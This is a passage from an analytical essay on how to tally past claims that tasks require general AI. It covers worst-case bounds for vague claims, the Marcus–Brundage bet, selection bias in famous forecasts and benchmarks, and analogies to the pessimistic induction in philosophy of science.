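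It is not obvious whom a rule against the benefit of the doubt should penalise when it is applied to AI-completeness claims. Suppose someone claims that no narrow system can understand a story, and a narrow program then answers questions about one. The claim fails if the rule is applied to the claimant, but it still stands if the rule is applied to the people who say the program refutes it.

### Worst-case bounds

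A count can include unscorable claims without pretending to know how they turned out. Imagine a hundred claims, of which 36 have fallen to narrow systems, 34 still stand and 30 are unscorable. If none of the 30 has really fallen, the fallen share is 36 percent. If all of them have, it is 66 percent. The econometrician Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds of this kind, from about 1990, for studies with missing data. With N claims, of which F have fallen and U are unscorable,

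F/N ≤ share fallen ≤ (F + U)/N

The width of the range is U/N, so a list of a thousand claims with the same proportions would still give a range of 36 to 66 percent. Only extra assumptions or clearer claims can narrow it.

Dropping the vague claims leaves 36 of 70 fallen, or 51 percent. This assumes that the 30 vague claims fell at the same rate as the others, so that about 15 of them have fallen. Someone who thinks vague claims tend to concern harder tasks could assume only that they fell no more often than precise ones, which gives a range of 36 to 51 percent. These figures count only claims that have already fallen. The share that are false could be anywhere from 36 to 100 percent, since the 34 standing claims may still fall.

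Arb's data show what the bounds can and cannot settle.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct if those are dropped | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35–56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40–54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28–39% |

Clarke has a better record than Heinlein however one judges the ambiguous predictions, though only by about one percentage point in the worst case. Asimov's range overlaps Heinlein's, so his lead over Heinlein depends on how those predictions are judged, even though it looks comfortable when they are dropped.

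The method accounts for missing verdicts but not for disagreement between assessors. Armstrong's first group of volunteers gives a range of 42 to 54 percent for Kurzweil's predictions, but the Youtopia group's figure is 30 percent, well below that range.

Vague claims also differ from Manski's missing data. A missing survey answer exists but the researcher doesn't have it, whereas a vague claim may have no answer until somebody decides what it means. One such decision may settle many claims at once. If each of the 30 vague claims had an independent even chance of having fallen, the total would usually be between 46 and 56. If all 30 depend on what counts as "understanding", the total could easily be 36 or 66, so the ends of the range are more plausible than they look.

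### Are vague claims a different kind of claim?

Dropping unscorable claims can bias the count if they differ from the rest. Turing's list suggests that they do, because its hardest items to score are about feeling and self-awareness. A claim about understanding may be vague because the claimant cares about something that no particular task captures. Without such claims, the count leans toward tasks with a definite test for success, which Roitblat thinks are the tasks narrow systems are best suited to.

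In Arb's data, 8 of Asimov's 23 predictions about what technology would be able to do were ambiguous or near misses, compared with 6 of his 43 other predictions. Of the predictions Arb could score, 73 percent of those about technology were correct, against 32 percent of the others. If his ambiguous predictions came true at the rates for their own groups, his overall score would rise only from 44 to 47 percent. Heinlein's ambiguous predictions were also concentrated in technology, while Clarke's were not. Estimating outcomes this way requires some scorable predictions in each group, and there may be none among claims about real understanding.

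How much it matters to exclude vague claims depends on the claim a forecaster wants to judge. For a claim that no narrow system will reach a stated score on a stated test, the precise claims of the past are the right comparison, and the vague ones can be left out. But a rate calculated from claims about games and tests is a poor guide to judging a claim that no narrow system will ever really understand a novel.

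A vague word can also make a claim hard to reject after the evidence has turned against it. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, said in 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, notes that Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025. A very literal scorer would still have to list the claim as unresolved, because a company can be dying without having died yet, although Luu thinks this reading would not be in the spirit of what Zitron said.

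### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The person who made a vague claim is best placed to make it precise, preferably before anyone knows the outcome. *My Bet*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes one attempt. AI models gave good results only when a request left plenty of room for interpretation, and a commenter called Vitor wrote that truly solving this flaw "seems AI-complete to me". Vitor offered to bet on it and asked for ideas on how to define the terms. The blog's author took the bet.

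A more elaborate case involves Gary Marcus, a scientist and writer well known for his scepticism about generative AI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on a bet on 30 December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, expected fast progress. The bet covers ten tasks, drawn from two lists that Marcus had earlier proposed as marks of AGI and of intelligence on a par with leading humans:

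1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer similar questions, going beyond the literal text as an ordinary reader would.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations, meaning invented facts.
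4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably produce bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert. Gluing existing libraries together does not count.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
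8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, on the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, again on that condition.
10. Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage's bet includes versions of two of Turing's items that judges can at least attempt to score. Knowing when to laugh at a film is part of having a sense of humour, and a Nobel-caliber discovery would be something really new. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware.

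Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. As an ordinary wager, this makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91 percent, and a note on the bet attributes the odds to his strong confidence. But less is at stake than the sums suggest, because both men promised to donate their money whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charity.

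A task can count even if nobody has done it, as long as the judges find it technically feasible at a modest cost. The suggested figure is a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Systems may be tailored somewhat to a task, but a completely bespoke system for a single task is not allowed, and ten completely separate systems would not qualify. Both men must agree on the judges, who have broad discretion. The judges may consult anyone, take months, and rule on how general the successful systems are.

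Marcus and Brundage later clarified two tasks. Biographies and obituaries must match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. The mathematics task changed more, after Daniel Litt raised concerns with Ernest Davis, who had framed it and whose review of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* was discussed earlier. The test now uses only proofs that rely on definitions and theorems already in formal mathematics libraries, or that a reader can trace back to such libraries through at most N extra pages, with N still to be announced. To pass, a system must convert all 20 papers, drawn from different areas. Restricting the proofs makes the task easier, but the pass mark is strict. If errors were independent, a system that got each paper right 97 percent of the time would have only about a 54 percent chance of passing.

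Other terms need interpreting too, including "engaging", "persuasive", "little or no human involvement" and, most of all, "Pulitzer-caliber". In 2012 the Pulitzer board itself could not agree on a winner for fiction and gave no prize. Three of the ten tasks ask for prize-caliber work, and Brundage cannot reach the threshold without at least one of them, even if AI systems can do the other seven. The judges would also have to decide whether a mathematical proof can be a scientific discovery.

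The bet is still open. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, published on 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) put the number of tasks solved at about zero. He thinks machines still struggle with many things that smart people can usually do, such as not making things up. *2025 in AI predictions*, an outside assessment, marked as correct his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, but added that AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

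Forecasters also favoured Marcus at the start. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83 percent chance, far from the confidence that Brundage's odds implied. But forecasters on the site thought the tasks were within reach. They gave AI a 99 percent chance of reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90 percent chance of converting arbitrary proofs. Those forecasts are almost two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

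Part of the disagreement is about how to read the terms. Several tasks require reliable or error-free work, so an impressive result that a system cannot repeat is not enough. This supports a low count. But the bet concerns what a team could achieve with a million dollars and ten person-weeks, so counting only what existing products do unaided may give too low a number, which favors Brundage. Marcus's figure is one party's estimate, and the judges could reasonably arrive at a higher one.

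Whoever wins, the bet will test a forecast better than it tests an AI-completeness claim. A win for Marcus would show only that fewer than eight of the tasks were feasible by the end of 2027, which would leave open whether the tasks require general intelligence. A win for Brundage would not refute the claim that they do, because both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Narrow systems that each did one task would refute it, but the rules do not allow ten separate systems to win the bet.

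## Which claims are remembered, and which tasks are tried?

Marcus and Brundage announced their bet three years before its deadline, so it will stay on record whoever wins. Most AI-completeness claims, by contrast, are counted only if somebody remembers them, finds the wording and thinks it worth repeating. Writers repeat claims that a machine has just contradicted, such as Hofstadter's sentence about chess, because they make good anecdotes, but have nothing to report about a task that no machine has done yet. Cautious claims are even less likely to be repeated, because a person who wrote only that a task "may" need general intelligence isn't embarrassed when a machine does it.

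The effect can be large. Suppose F claims have fallen and S still stand, and writers quote a fallen claim with probability q₁ and a standing one with probability q₂. On the resulting list,

fallen : standing = (F × q₁) : (S × q₂)

In the earlier example of a hundred invented claims, 36 had fallen after thirty years and 64 still stood. If writers are ten times as likely to quote a fallen claim as one that still stands, about 85 percent of the claims they quote will be fallen ones. The percentage would be about the same if only 10 of the hundred had fallen and writers were fifty times as likely to quote those.

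### Famous predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases. In one, from 1955, four leading scientists proposed a summer study at Dartmouth College, where ten researchers would try to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. The scientists expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems within two months. In another, from ten years later, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in the field, compared AI research to alchemy and predicted that the optimism would fade. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that by all reasonable measures the Dartmouth forecast should have been much more reliable than Dreyfus's, but that the opposite happened. One of their main lessons was that experts are generally overconfident.

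Armstrong announced the paper in a LessWrong post with the same title, and a commenter objected that its examples had already been selected for fame. The commenter argued that outsiders become famous for extraordinary claims that turn out to be right, while groups of experts become famous for being spectacularly wrong. If some experts had met in the 1960s and made very cautious claims, hardly anyone would know about them today, and the paper would not have included them.

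Dreyfus and Dartmouth fit this description well, and the case of another early critic supports it. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, read Dreyfus's 1965 report and started a 1961 book by Mortimer Taube, a librarian. Taube argued, among other things, that translation requires intuition, which computers cannot have. Muehlhauser found Dreyfus impressive in hindsight and gave up on Taube after four chapters. Both were outsiders who attacked AI in the 1960s, but Dreyfus, who had the better arguments, is the one who usually appears in histories of expert error.

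One person replied that the objection was very valid, but that overconfidence is almost universal and also appears in polls, where fame plays no part. The earliest poll that Muehlhauser found dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists. About 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent after more than 50 years. The organisers do not seem to have asked how confident people were, so we can't tell from this poll whether they were overconfident. But it suggests that the famous optimists were unusual. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", while the largest group in the poll expected to wait more than 50 years. Armstrong and colleagues mention the same survey in a footnote, as a single piece of evidence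 that experts who choose to publish forecasts may differ from the rest of their field.

Studies of forecasting outside AI also suggest that bold forecasters are more likely to become famous. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who scored political experts' predictions, found that the more famous experts did worse, according to CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006). In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he advised experts who want media attention to be strident and claim to know more than they do. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts to show that correctly predicting an extreme event may indicate poor judgement. NYU Stern explains that extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the information seldom predict them,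 while those who trust their gut predict them more often and are occasionally right.

Tetlock agreed with the interviewer on WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that the public mostly forgets the wrong predictions of "hedgehogs", experts who apply one big idea to everything. Hedgehogs make more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions, but they are less accurate overall. A collection of quotations may lean toward hits or misses, depending on who collected them and why, but either kind is likely to leave out cautious forecasters.

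### Quotations that are worse than the originals

Muehlhauser traced many early AI forecasts to their sources. He concluded that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real but that some of its best-known quotations exaggerate it. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he said people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. This qualification softens his forecast about jobs more than his forecast about machines, because a person can have a comparative advantage at a task that a machine does better.

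A second quotation may not be genuine. In 1970, *Life* magazine reported that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied saying this and later called the quotation made up. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser could not establish what Minsky expected in 1970, but he doubted the magazine. Doubtful quotations also circulate outside AI. *Scientific American* suggests that the most quoted bad prediction in technology may be a remark attributed to Bill Gates, that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody, and adds that there is no evidence he ever said it.

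The cautious forecasts of the period are much less familiar. John McCarthy, who helped organise the Dartmouth study, said in 1977 that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", so his forecast cannot be counted as a failure for several centuries. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that people and computers might work in partnership for fifteen years before machines could do much thinking alone, then added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Most early AI papers gave no forecast. Muehlhauser thinks many of their authors may have doubted that progress would be fast but had less reason than the optimists to write about it.

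He also quotes a history of the field according to which some young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". These researchers were optimists who worked on chess because they thought it was a route to general intelligence. A tally that treats every failed claim about chess as a failure of scepticism therefore misclassifies some of those claims.

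### Who publishes a forecast?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has tried to measure how far published forecasts differ from what people in general expect. Its *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives five reasons why forecasts of early human-level AI appear in print more often than forecasts of late arrival.

- People tend to state beliefs that they think others do not share, which favours both very early and very late dates.
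- Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer the more alarming book.
- Collectors may record only one side of a disagreement. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and a collection of forecasts credited Kurzweil with a prediction but not Kapor.
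- Some people who expect a late date never mention it. Imagine ten authors who write books about the year 2050 and expect human-level AI in ten different decades of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will discuss it. Their median date is about 2025, while the median for all ten is about 2050.
- People who expect fast progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and AI researchers make most of the forecasts.

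The first four should matter less in surveys, because people who receive a questionnaire usually answer whatever it asks. AI Impacts therefore compared surveys with public statements. The median prediction was less than a decade earlier in public statements than in surveys, though AI Impacts calls this a very rough estimate.

This comparison can miss much of the fifth bias, because surveys also go mostly to researchers. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts counted 80 percent of its recorded surveys as aimed at AI researchers, about half of them at people working on AGI. It then compared forecasters in a collection assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AGI researchers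 were a small part of the field but made 13 of the 41 statements dated after 2000.

The two-decade gap is probably close to the most that selection could explain, and selection may account for much less of it. People who work on AGI may know something their colleagues don't, or they may start thinking wishfully after they join. AI Impacts could not rule out expertise as an explanation. The collection also draws on a narrow group of people. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the forecasts in a version of it came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. He thought many of the forecasts were included because they were easy to find.

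These figures all concern dates, and none measures whether people are too quick to say that a task needs general intelligence. Some of the mechanisms could also apply to AI-completeness claims. If people mostly publish such claims when they sound surprising, for instance because the task looks easy, the published claims may fail more often than those researchers hold but don't publish. But AI Impacts did not study this, and its estimate of under a decade cannot be converted into a share of false claims.

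### Lists chosen by outcome

Optimists and sceptics about AI have both been wrong often enough for their opponents to compile lists of their errors. Patrick Grady's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) collects 37 forecasts of AGI, superintelligence and mass unemployment, the earliest from 1958. Some are still open, and each closed entry explains why the forecast was incorrect. The archive has no category for forecasts that came true, so the failure rate among its closed entries would be 100 percent however well forecasters had done. Minsky's disputed 1970 forecast is listed as closed because no generally intelligent system existed by 1978.

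Grady writes that the purpose is "neither ridicule nor vindication". A record of what prominent people promised is useful for judging those people, but it can't supply a base rate for optimistic forecasts.

The popular counterpart is a list of things that machines supposedly could never do. Digital Trends' *A.I. can do almost anything now* (2018) begins by calling it a fool's errand to predict what AI cannot do. It reports that sceptics have named tasks such as chess, composing music and driving, and that machines have proved them wrong almost every time. It names no sceptics and gives no dates. The article then lists six things that machines could not do in 2018, including writing funny jokes, writing good novels and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. It says the coffee task needs "a generalized, multi-purpose intelligence", which is an AI-completeness claim, although the article opened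 by warning readers against such predictions. Someone who writes a similar article in 2030 will be tempted to quote whichever of these tasks machines can do by then.

The two kinds of list are compatible, because optimists may have been wrong about when general intelligence would arrive while sceptics were wrong about which tasks required it. A single mistake could also put an entry on both lists. Muehlhauser suggests that believing chess would lead to general intelligence encouraged some early AGI forecasts. If so, a person who held that belief was wrong about the date because they were wrong about what chess required.

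Two people can also score the same record in opposite ways. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong page, includes an account of problems that Marcus published in January 2020 because the language model GPT-2 got them wrong. Two years later, GPT-3 got most of them right, and Marcus had a new list of fifteen. The account presents this as a series of failures. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus called his own record "remarkably good". Defending an article about GPT-3 that he had written with Ernest Davis, he argued that newer models had fixed some of the specific examples but none of the general problems, such as reasoning about physical and social situations. Critics who count examples will disagree with a sceptic who counts kinds of problem, even if they all use the same test results. The next section discusses whether a new version of an old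 test should count as a new claim.

A complete record is the obvious remedy, and the State of AI Report has published both a complete record and a selection. As noted earlier, fewer than half of the forecasts on its full list were clear hits. A separate page, *The Calls We Got Right*, describes only the strongest successes, though it notes that one of them, about opposition to data centres, earned only a partial grade. Someone who found only that page would think the forecasters were almost always right.

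### Which tasks do researchers discuss?

Digital Trends also notes in passing that much of the progress in AI came in response to statements that a computer would never do something. If that is right, engineers are more likely to attempt a task named in a famous claim than one named in an obscure claim, so the famous claim is more likely to be disproved early and then quoted by writers.

More generally, a narrow system will rarely master a task unless somebody tries to automate it, and people choose which tasks to try. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published by AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used this point to criticise one of the best-known generalisations about AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec had written in 1988 that computers easily reach adult level at intelligence tests or draughts but can hardly match a one-year-old at perception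 and movement. Others turned this into a rule that tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, and vice versa.

Narayanan sorted tasks into four groups, with examples of each.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or stock prices |

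He argued that researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people but hard for computers, or the reverse. Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both, and these get little attention. Tasks that are hard for both offer so little hope of progress that serious researchers tend to avoid them. Soccer, which is easy for people, is interesting because they show that it can be done, and web search, which is easy for computers, is interesting because it is so useful.

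Suppose there are 25 tasks in each cell. The correlation between being easy for people and being easy for AI is

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

where a and b are the numbers in the top row, from left to right, and c and d are those in the bottom row. With 25 in every cell, ad and bc are both 625, so the correlation is 0. Now leave out the two cells that researchers ignore. Then a and d are 0, b and c are 25, and the correlation is −625/625, or −1. The rule looks perfect, although no task has become any easier or harder. The neglect need not be total. If researchers discuss all 50 tasks in the interesting cells and 5 from each of the others, the correlation is still −0.67.

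Narayanan gives no count of real tasks, and the equal cells are only for illustration. His argument shows that selection could produce the whole pattern, but it doesn't show that the correlation across all tasks is zero, so it doesn't support his claim that the paradox has no predictive power. Testing that claim would require a list of tasks chosen without regard to how interesting they are, with difficulty ratings for both people and machines.

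He also points out that people used to cite computer vision as a standard example of something easy for humans and hard for AI, but stopped after deep learning transformed object recognition in about 2012. The examples that accompany the paradox are therefore the tasks that are still hard, and the rule seems to hold because its supporters replace any that stop being hard. A tally of failed AI-completeness claims has the opposite selection effect, since it includes vision only once vision stops being hard for AI.

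### What benchmarks measure

Researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Tasks with clear scoring rules that are easy to apply attract more work because researchers can show improvement and can often use the scores to train the system. Narayanan suggests that this is why chess programs improved so much more than programs for legal reasoning. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately, but nobody can quickly and accurately judge millions of legal arguments.

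The way researchers build benchmarks fits this account. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 81 percent scored answers at least partly by exact match with a correct answer, and 41 percent used only that method. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Designers took all their questions from readily available data in 12 percent of the benchmarks, and some of their questions in another 27 percent. Only 17 percent used any random sampling from a defined set of possible tasks.

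Convenience can change what a result means. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it does with larger numbers.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared the US labour market with 43 benchmarks (72,342 tasks) for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in settings such as a web browser. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to occupations and activities in a government database, and human annotators agreed with about nine in ten of the 90 matches they checked. The tasks were overwhelmingly from computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6 percent of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4 percent of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3 percent,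 although 88 percent of management work and 70 percent of legal work is digital.

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience", by which they mean that designers prefer tasks with simple instructions and easily checked results. They infer this from the pattern and did not ask the designers. Designers may also favor programming tasks because most of them are programmers and know that work best, or because, as Wang and colleagues note, better software skills could help with many other kinds of work.

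One can reply that a fair sample of all tasks is the wrong goal. Nobody needs a forecast of when AI will be able to judge the brightness of an image, and a base rate that included thousands of such tasks would be useless. Someone who wants to know whether AI will soon do a task that companies and researchers care about should look at similar past tasks, which are the ones people tried. Some newer benchmarks are explicitly designed on this reasoning. *JobBench* (2026) describes two of them as choosing tasks mainly by economic value: GDPval, in which experts grade economically valuable work, and the Remote Labor Index, which scores whole freelance projects.

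This is a good reply to Narayanan's argument if the forecast is about a task of the same kind, but it is a weaker defence of the benchmarks that researchers have mostly used. Those benchmarks barely cover management, which is valuable and largely digital, so they were a poor guide even to the work people pay for. The reply also fails for anyone who wants to know whether AI-completeness claims are true, because whether anyone has funded a task doesn't affect whether a claim about it is true.

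### Which way the share moves

Selectively quoting failed claims raises the share of failures on a list, and so does concentrating effort on certain tasks. Suppose one claim in five concerns a task that is easy to score, and after thirty years 70 percent of those claims have failed, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Overall, 22 percent of the claims have failed. If four-fifths of the claims on a list concern easily scored tasks, 58 percent of the claims on it will have failed, even if its compiler never looked at the outcomes.

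Untried tasks bias the count in the opposite direction, because an ordinary count records claims about them as standing, as if engineers had worked on the tasks and failed. Suppose that 40 of the 64 standing claims in the invented hundred concern tasks that nobody has tried to automate. Then 36 percent of all the claims have fallen, but 60 percent (36 of 60) of the claims that somebody tested have fallen. If the untried tasks are much like the others, the full count greatly understates what narrow systems could have done by now. But if engineers avoided them because they looked hopeless, 60 percent is too high an estimate of the share that would have fallen if every task had been tried.

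A compiler could reduce this uncertainty by recording roughly how much work people have put into each unsolved task. Neither Togelius nor Digital Trends does so. When a claim has stood for thirty years, it matters a great deal whether a thousand engineers have attempted the task or none have.

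## Do many fallen tasks amount to many independent refutations?

When a machine masters a task that people thought required general intelligence, somebody usually names another task that machines still can't do. After chess, many people pointed to Go. Each new task adds a claim to the record, and that claim fails too if machines soon master the task. A long list of failures may therefore come from repeated revisions of one idea. It may also come from one technical advance that let machines master many of the tasks. In either case, the list is weaker evidence about the next claim than its length suggests.

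### The AI effect and moving goalposts

The AI effect is the habit of deciding that a task never needed intelligence once a machine has done it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, called it an "odd paradox" that the field's successes pass into other fields and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* gives a shorter version, which he called Tesler's theorem: AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

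Critics of this habit call it moving the goalposts. Togelius describes the pattern but doesn't see it as a problem, because researchers learn from each success whether the task needed real intelligence. This reasoning is sound. Deep Blue was clearly a narrow system, so after it won, anyone who had thought that unbeatable chess required general intelligence had good reason to drop that claim.

How much confidence a sceptic's next claim deserves depends on why the earlier ones failed. Suppose a sceptic was 90 percent sure of each of five claims, and all five failed. If the claims were independent, the chance of this was 1 in 100,000, so the sceptic should conclude that their way of picking tasks is poor and be much less sure of a sixth. But if all five rested on one mistaken assumption, such as that a program can only follow rules its programmers have spelled out, the chance was 1 in 10. A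 sceptic who has given up that assumption could reasonably make a sixth claim on other grounds. A critic would therefore have to examine what the sixth claim rests on, which the number of earlier failures does not show.

The charge also requires that the same person moved the goalposts. Togelius writes about tasks that "we" thought essential for intelligence, but if one person names chess and another names Go, neither has changed their mind. Someone does move the goalposts if they rewrite a claim after it fails, for instance by saying that "playing chess" had always meant playing it with understanding. Anyone compiling a record should then list the original claim as refuted and the revised one as new.

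### The pessimistic induction

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar count for decades. Scientific realists hold that a theory that predicts well is probably at least roughly true, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. In 1981 Larry Laudan answered with a list of about a dozen once-successful theories that scientists now reject. They included the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of chemistry and the ether through which light supposedly travelled. He thought one could find half a dozen successful past theories that no longer seem to describe real things for every one that still does.

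Many philosophers read this as a "pessimistic induction", which argues that because most successful theories of the past were false, today's probably are too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* asks where the six-to-one ratio comes from and how to count theories. The same questions apply to tallies of AI tasks.

Marc Lange raised a different objection in 2002, that the pessimistic induction can commit what he called the turnover fallacy. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, illustrates the fallacy with a company whose ten-member board has had 240 changes in ten years. Nine directors may have served the whole time while one seat changed hands about every two weeks, so a new director can't conclude from the number of changes that most of the board will probably be gone within a year. Similarly, many discarded theories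 could all have been predecessors of a single current theory. Lange argued that the pessimist needs a stronger premise, "that at most past moments, most of the theories then accepted were false".

Saatsi accepts the point about induction but denies that it defeats Laudan. He reads Laudan as arguing that success is not a reliable sign of truth, rather than predicting that scientists will replace today's theories. That argument needs only a pool of successful theories, from any period, most of which were false. Saatsi also considers a statistical version, in which any one of today's theories is probably false if they have no visible advantage over the discarded ones, even in a field whose theories have never changed.

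### Ten claims over fifty years

Lange's objection also applies to AI-completeness claims. Suppose that ten such claims stand at any time. Nine are true, so no narrow system ever does their tasks. The tenth is false, and after two years a narrow system does its task. Someone then makes another false claim about a new task, and the same thing happens every two years. After 50 years, 25 of the 35 claims ever made, or 71 percent, have been refuted, even though nine in ten of the standing claims were true at every moment.

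The same tally could arise if all ten claims were false, each had a 5 percent chance of falling every year, and a new false claim replaced each one that fell.

| After 50 years | One weak claim at a time | Ten weak claims at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 35 | about 35 |
| Claims fallen | 25 (71%) | about 25 (71%) |
| Fallen among the ten claims that stood at the start | 1 | about 9 |
| False among the ten claims standing now | 1 | 10 |

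Anyone who has the dates can easily tell the two worlds apart. Lange's premise suggests taking all the claims that stood at some past moment and checking what became of them. A list of fallen tasks alone is not enough for this check.

The example helps sceptics less than it seems to. In the first world, every claim made after the start was false. A forecaster should judge a claim that has stood for fifty years far more favourably than the tally suggests, but a brand-new one more harshly than 71 percent implies. People who use the tally usually want to know about the next claim. If sceptics choose each new task mainly because machines currently fail at it, their new claims could have a terrible record while their old ones hold up well.

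Saatsi's reply applies only partly to AI-completeness claims. He points out that no realist has shown that truth is the best explanation for a theory's long survival. But the age of an AI-completeness claim can be evidence that it is true, because each serious attempt to build a narrow system for the task might have refuted it. Age adds little support if nobody has tried to build such a system.

Another part of the dispute does not apply to AI-completeness claims. Rival theories of heat contradict each other, so accepting a new one normally means rejecting the old one. But the claims that chess and translation each need general intelligence are compatible, so neither has to fail before the other can be accepted. Scientists also choose a new theory because it fits the evidence better than its predecessor, whereas a newly named task need only be one that machines can't do yet, which is weak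 evidence that it requires general intelligence.

The philosopher Peter Lewis made a further objection to Laudan that also applies to AI-completeness claims. Adapting the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's figures, suppose that one task in fifty requires general intelligence, and that experts correctly name all such tasks but also wrongly name 5 percent of the others. The experts are good judges by most standards, yet only about 29 percent of their claims are true, because most tasks don't require general intelligence. A poor record would be a reason to doubt their next claim, even though it would not show that they lack judgement.

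### Sampling theories at random

Moti Mizrahi, another philosopher, proposed to settle the argument by drawing past theories at random. In a 2013 sample of 40 theories, 72 percent were accepted, 15 percent abandoned and 12 percent under debate. In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, he drew a second sample. He searched two scientific dictionaries and a companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit", then used a random number generator to pick 40 of the 1,046 resulting entries. He classed 32 as accepted, 3 as abandoned (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis) and 5 as debated.

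A random draw is better than a list of famous failures, but it is only as representative as the collection it comes from. Dictionaries of chemistry and physics mainly explain what scientists use today, so they probably underrepresent discarded ideas, even though phlogiston and caloric have entries. The sample also includes terms like "atom", "enzyme" and "oxidation", which are hardly theories of the kind Laudan had in mind. Mizrahi's further samples, drawn from journal articles published since the early 1980s, underrepresent discarded ideas even more. He compares the 32 current posits he found in one of these samples with the 12 abandoned ones on Laudan's list, but the two lists were compiled in different ways, so comparing their lengths does not give a failure rate.

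Mizrahi's method would suit AI-completeness claims if someone had compiled a collection of them without regard to what machines later did. The age of the claims would still matter. Mizrahi cites Ludwig Fahrbach's estimate that every theory on Laudan's list was abandoned during the period that produced the first 5 percent of all scientific work. If AI-completeness claims have multiplied in the same way, most are recent, and a random sample would consist largely of claims that engineers have had little time to refute.

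### ARC-AGI: one fall or three?

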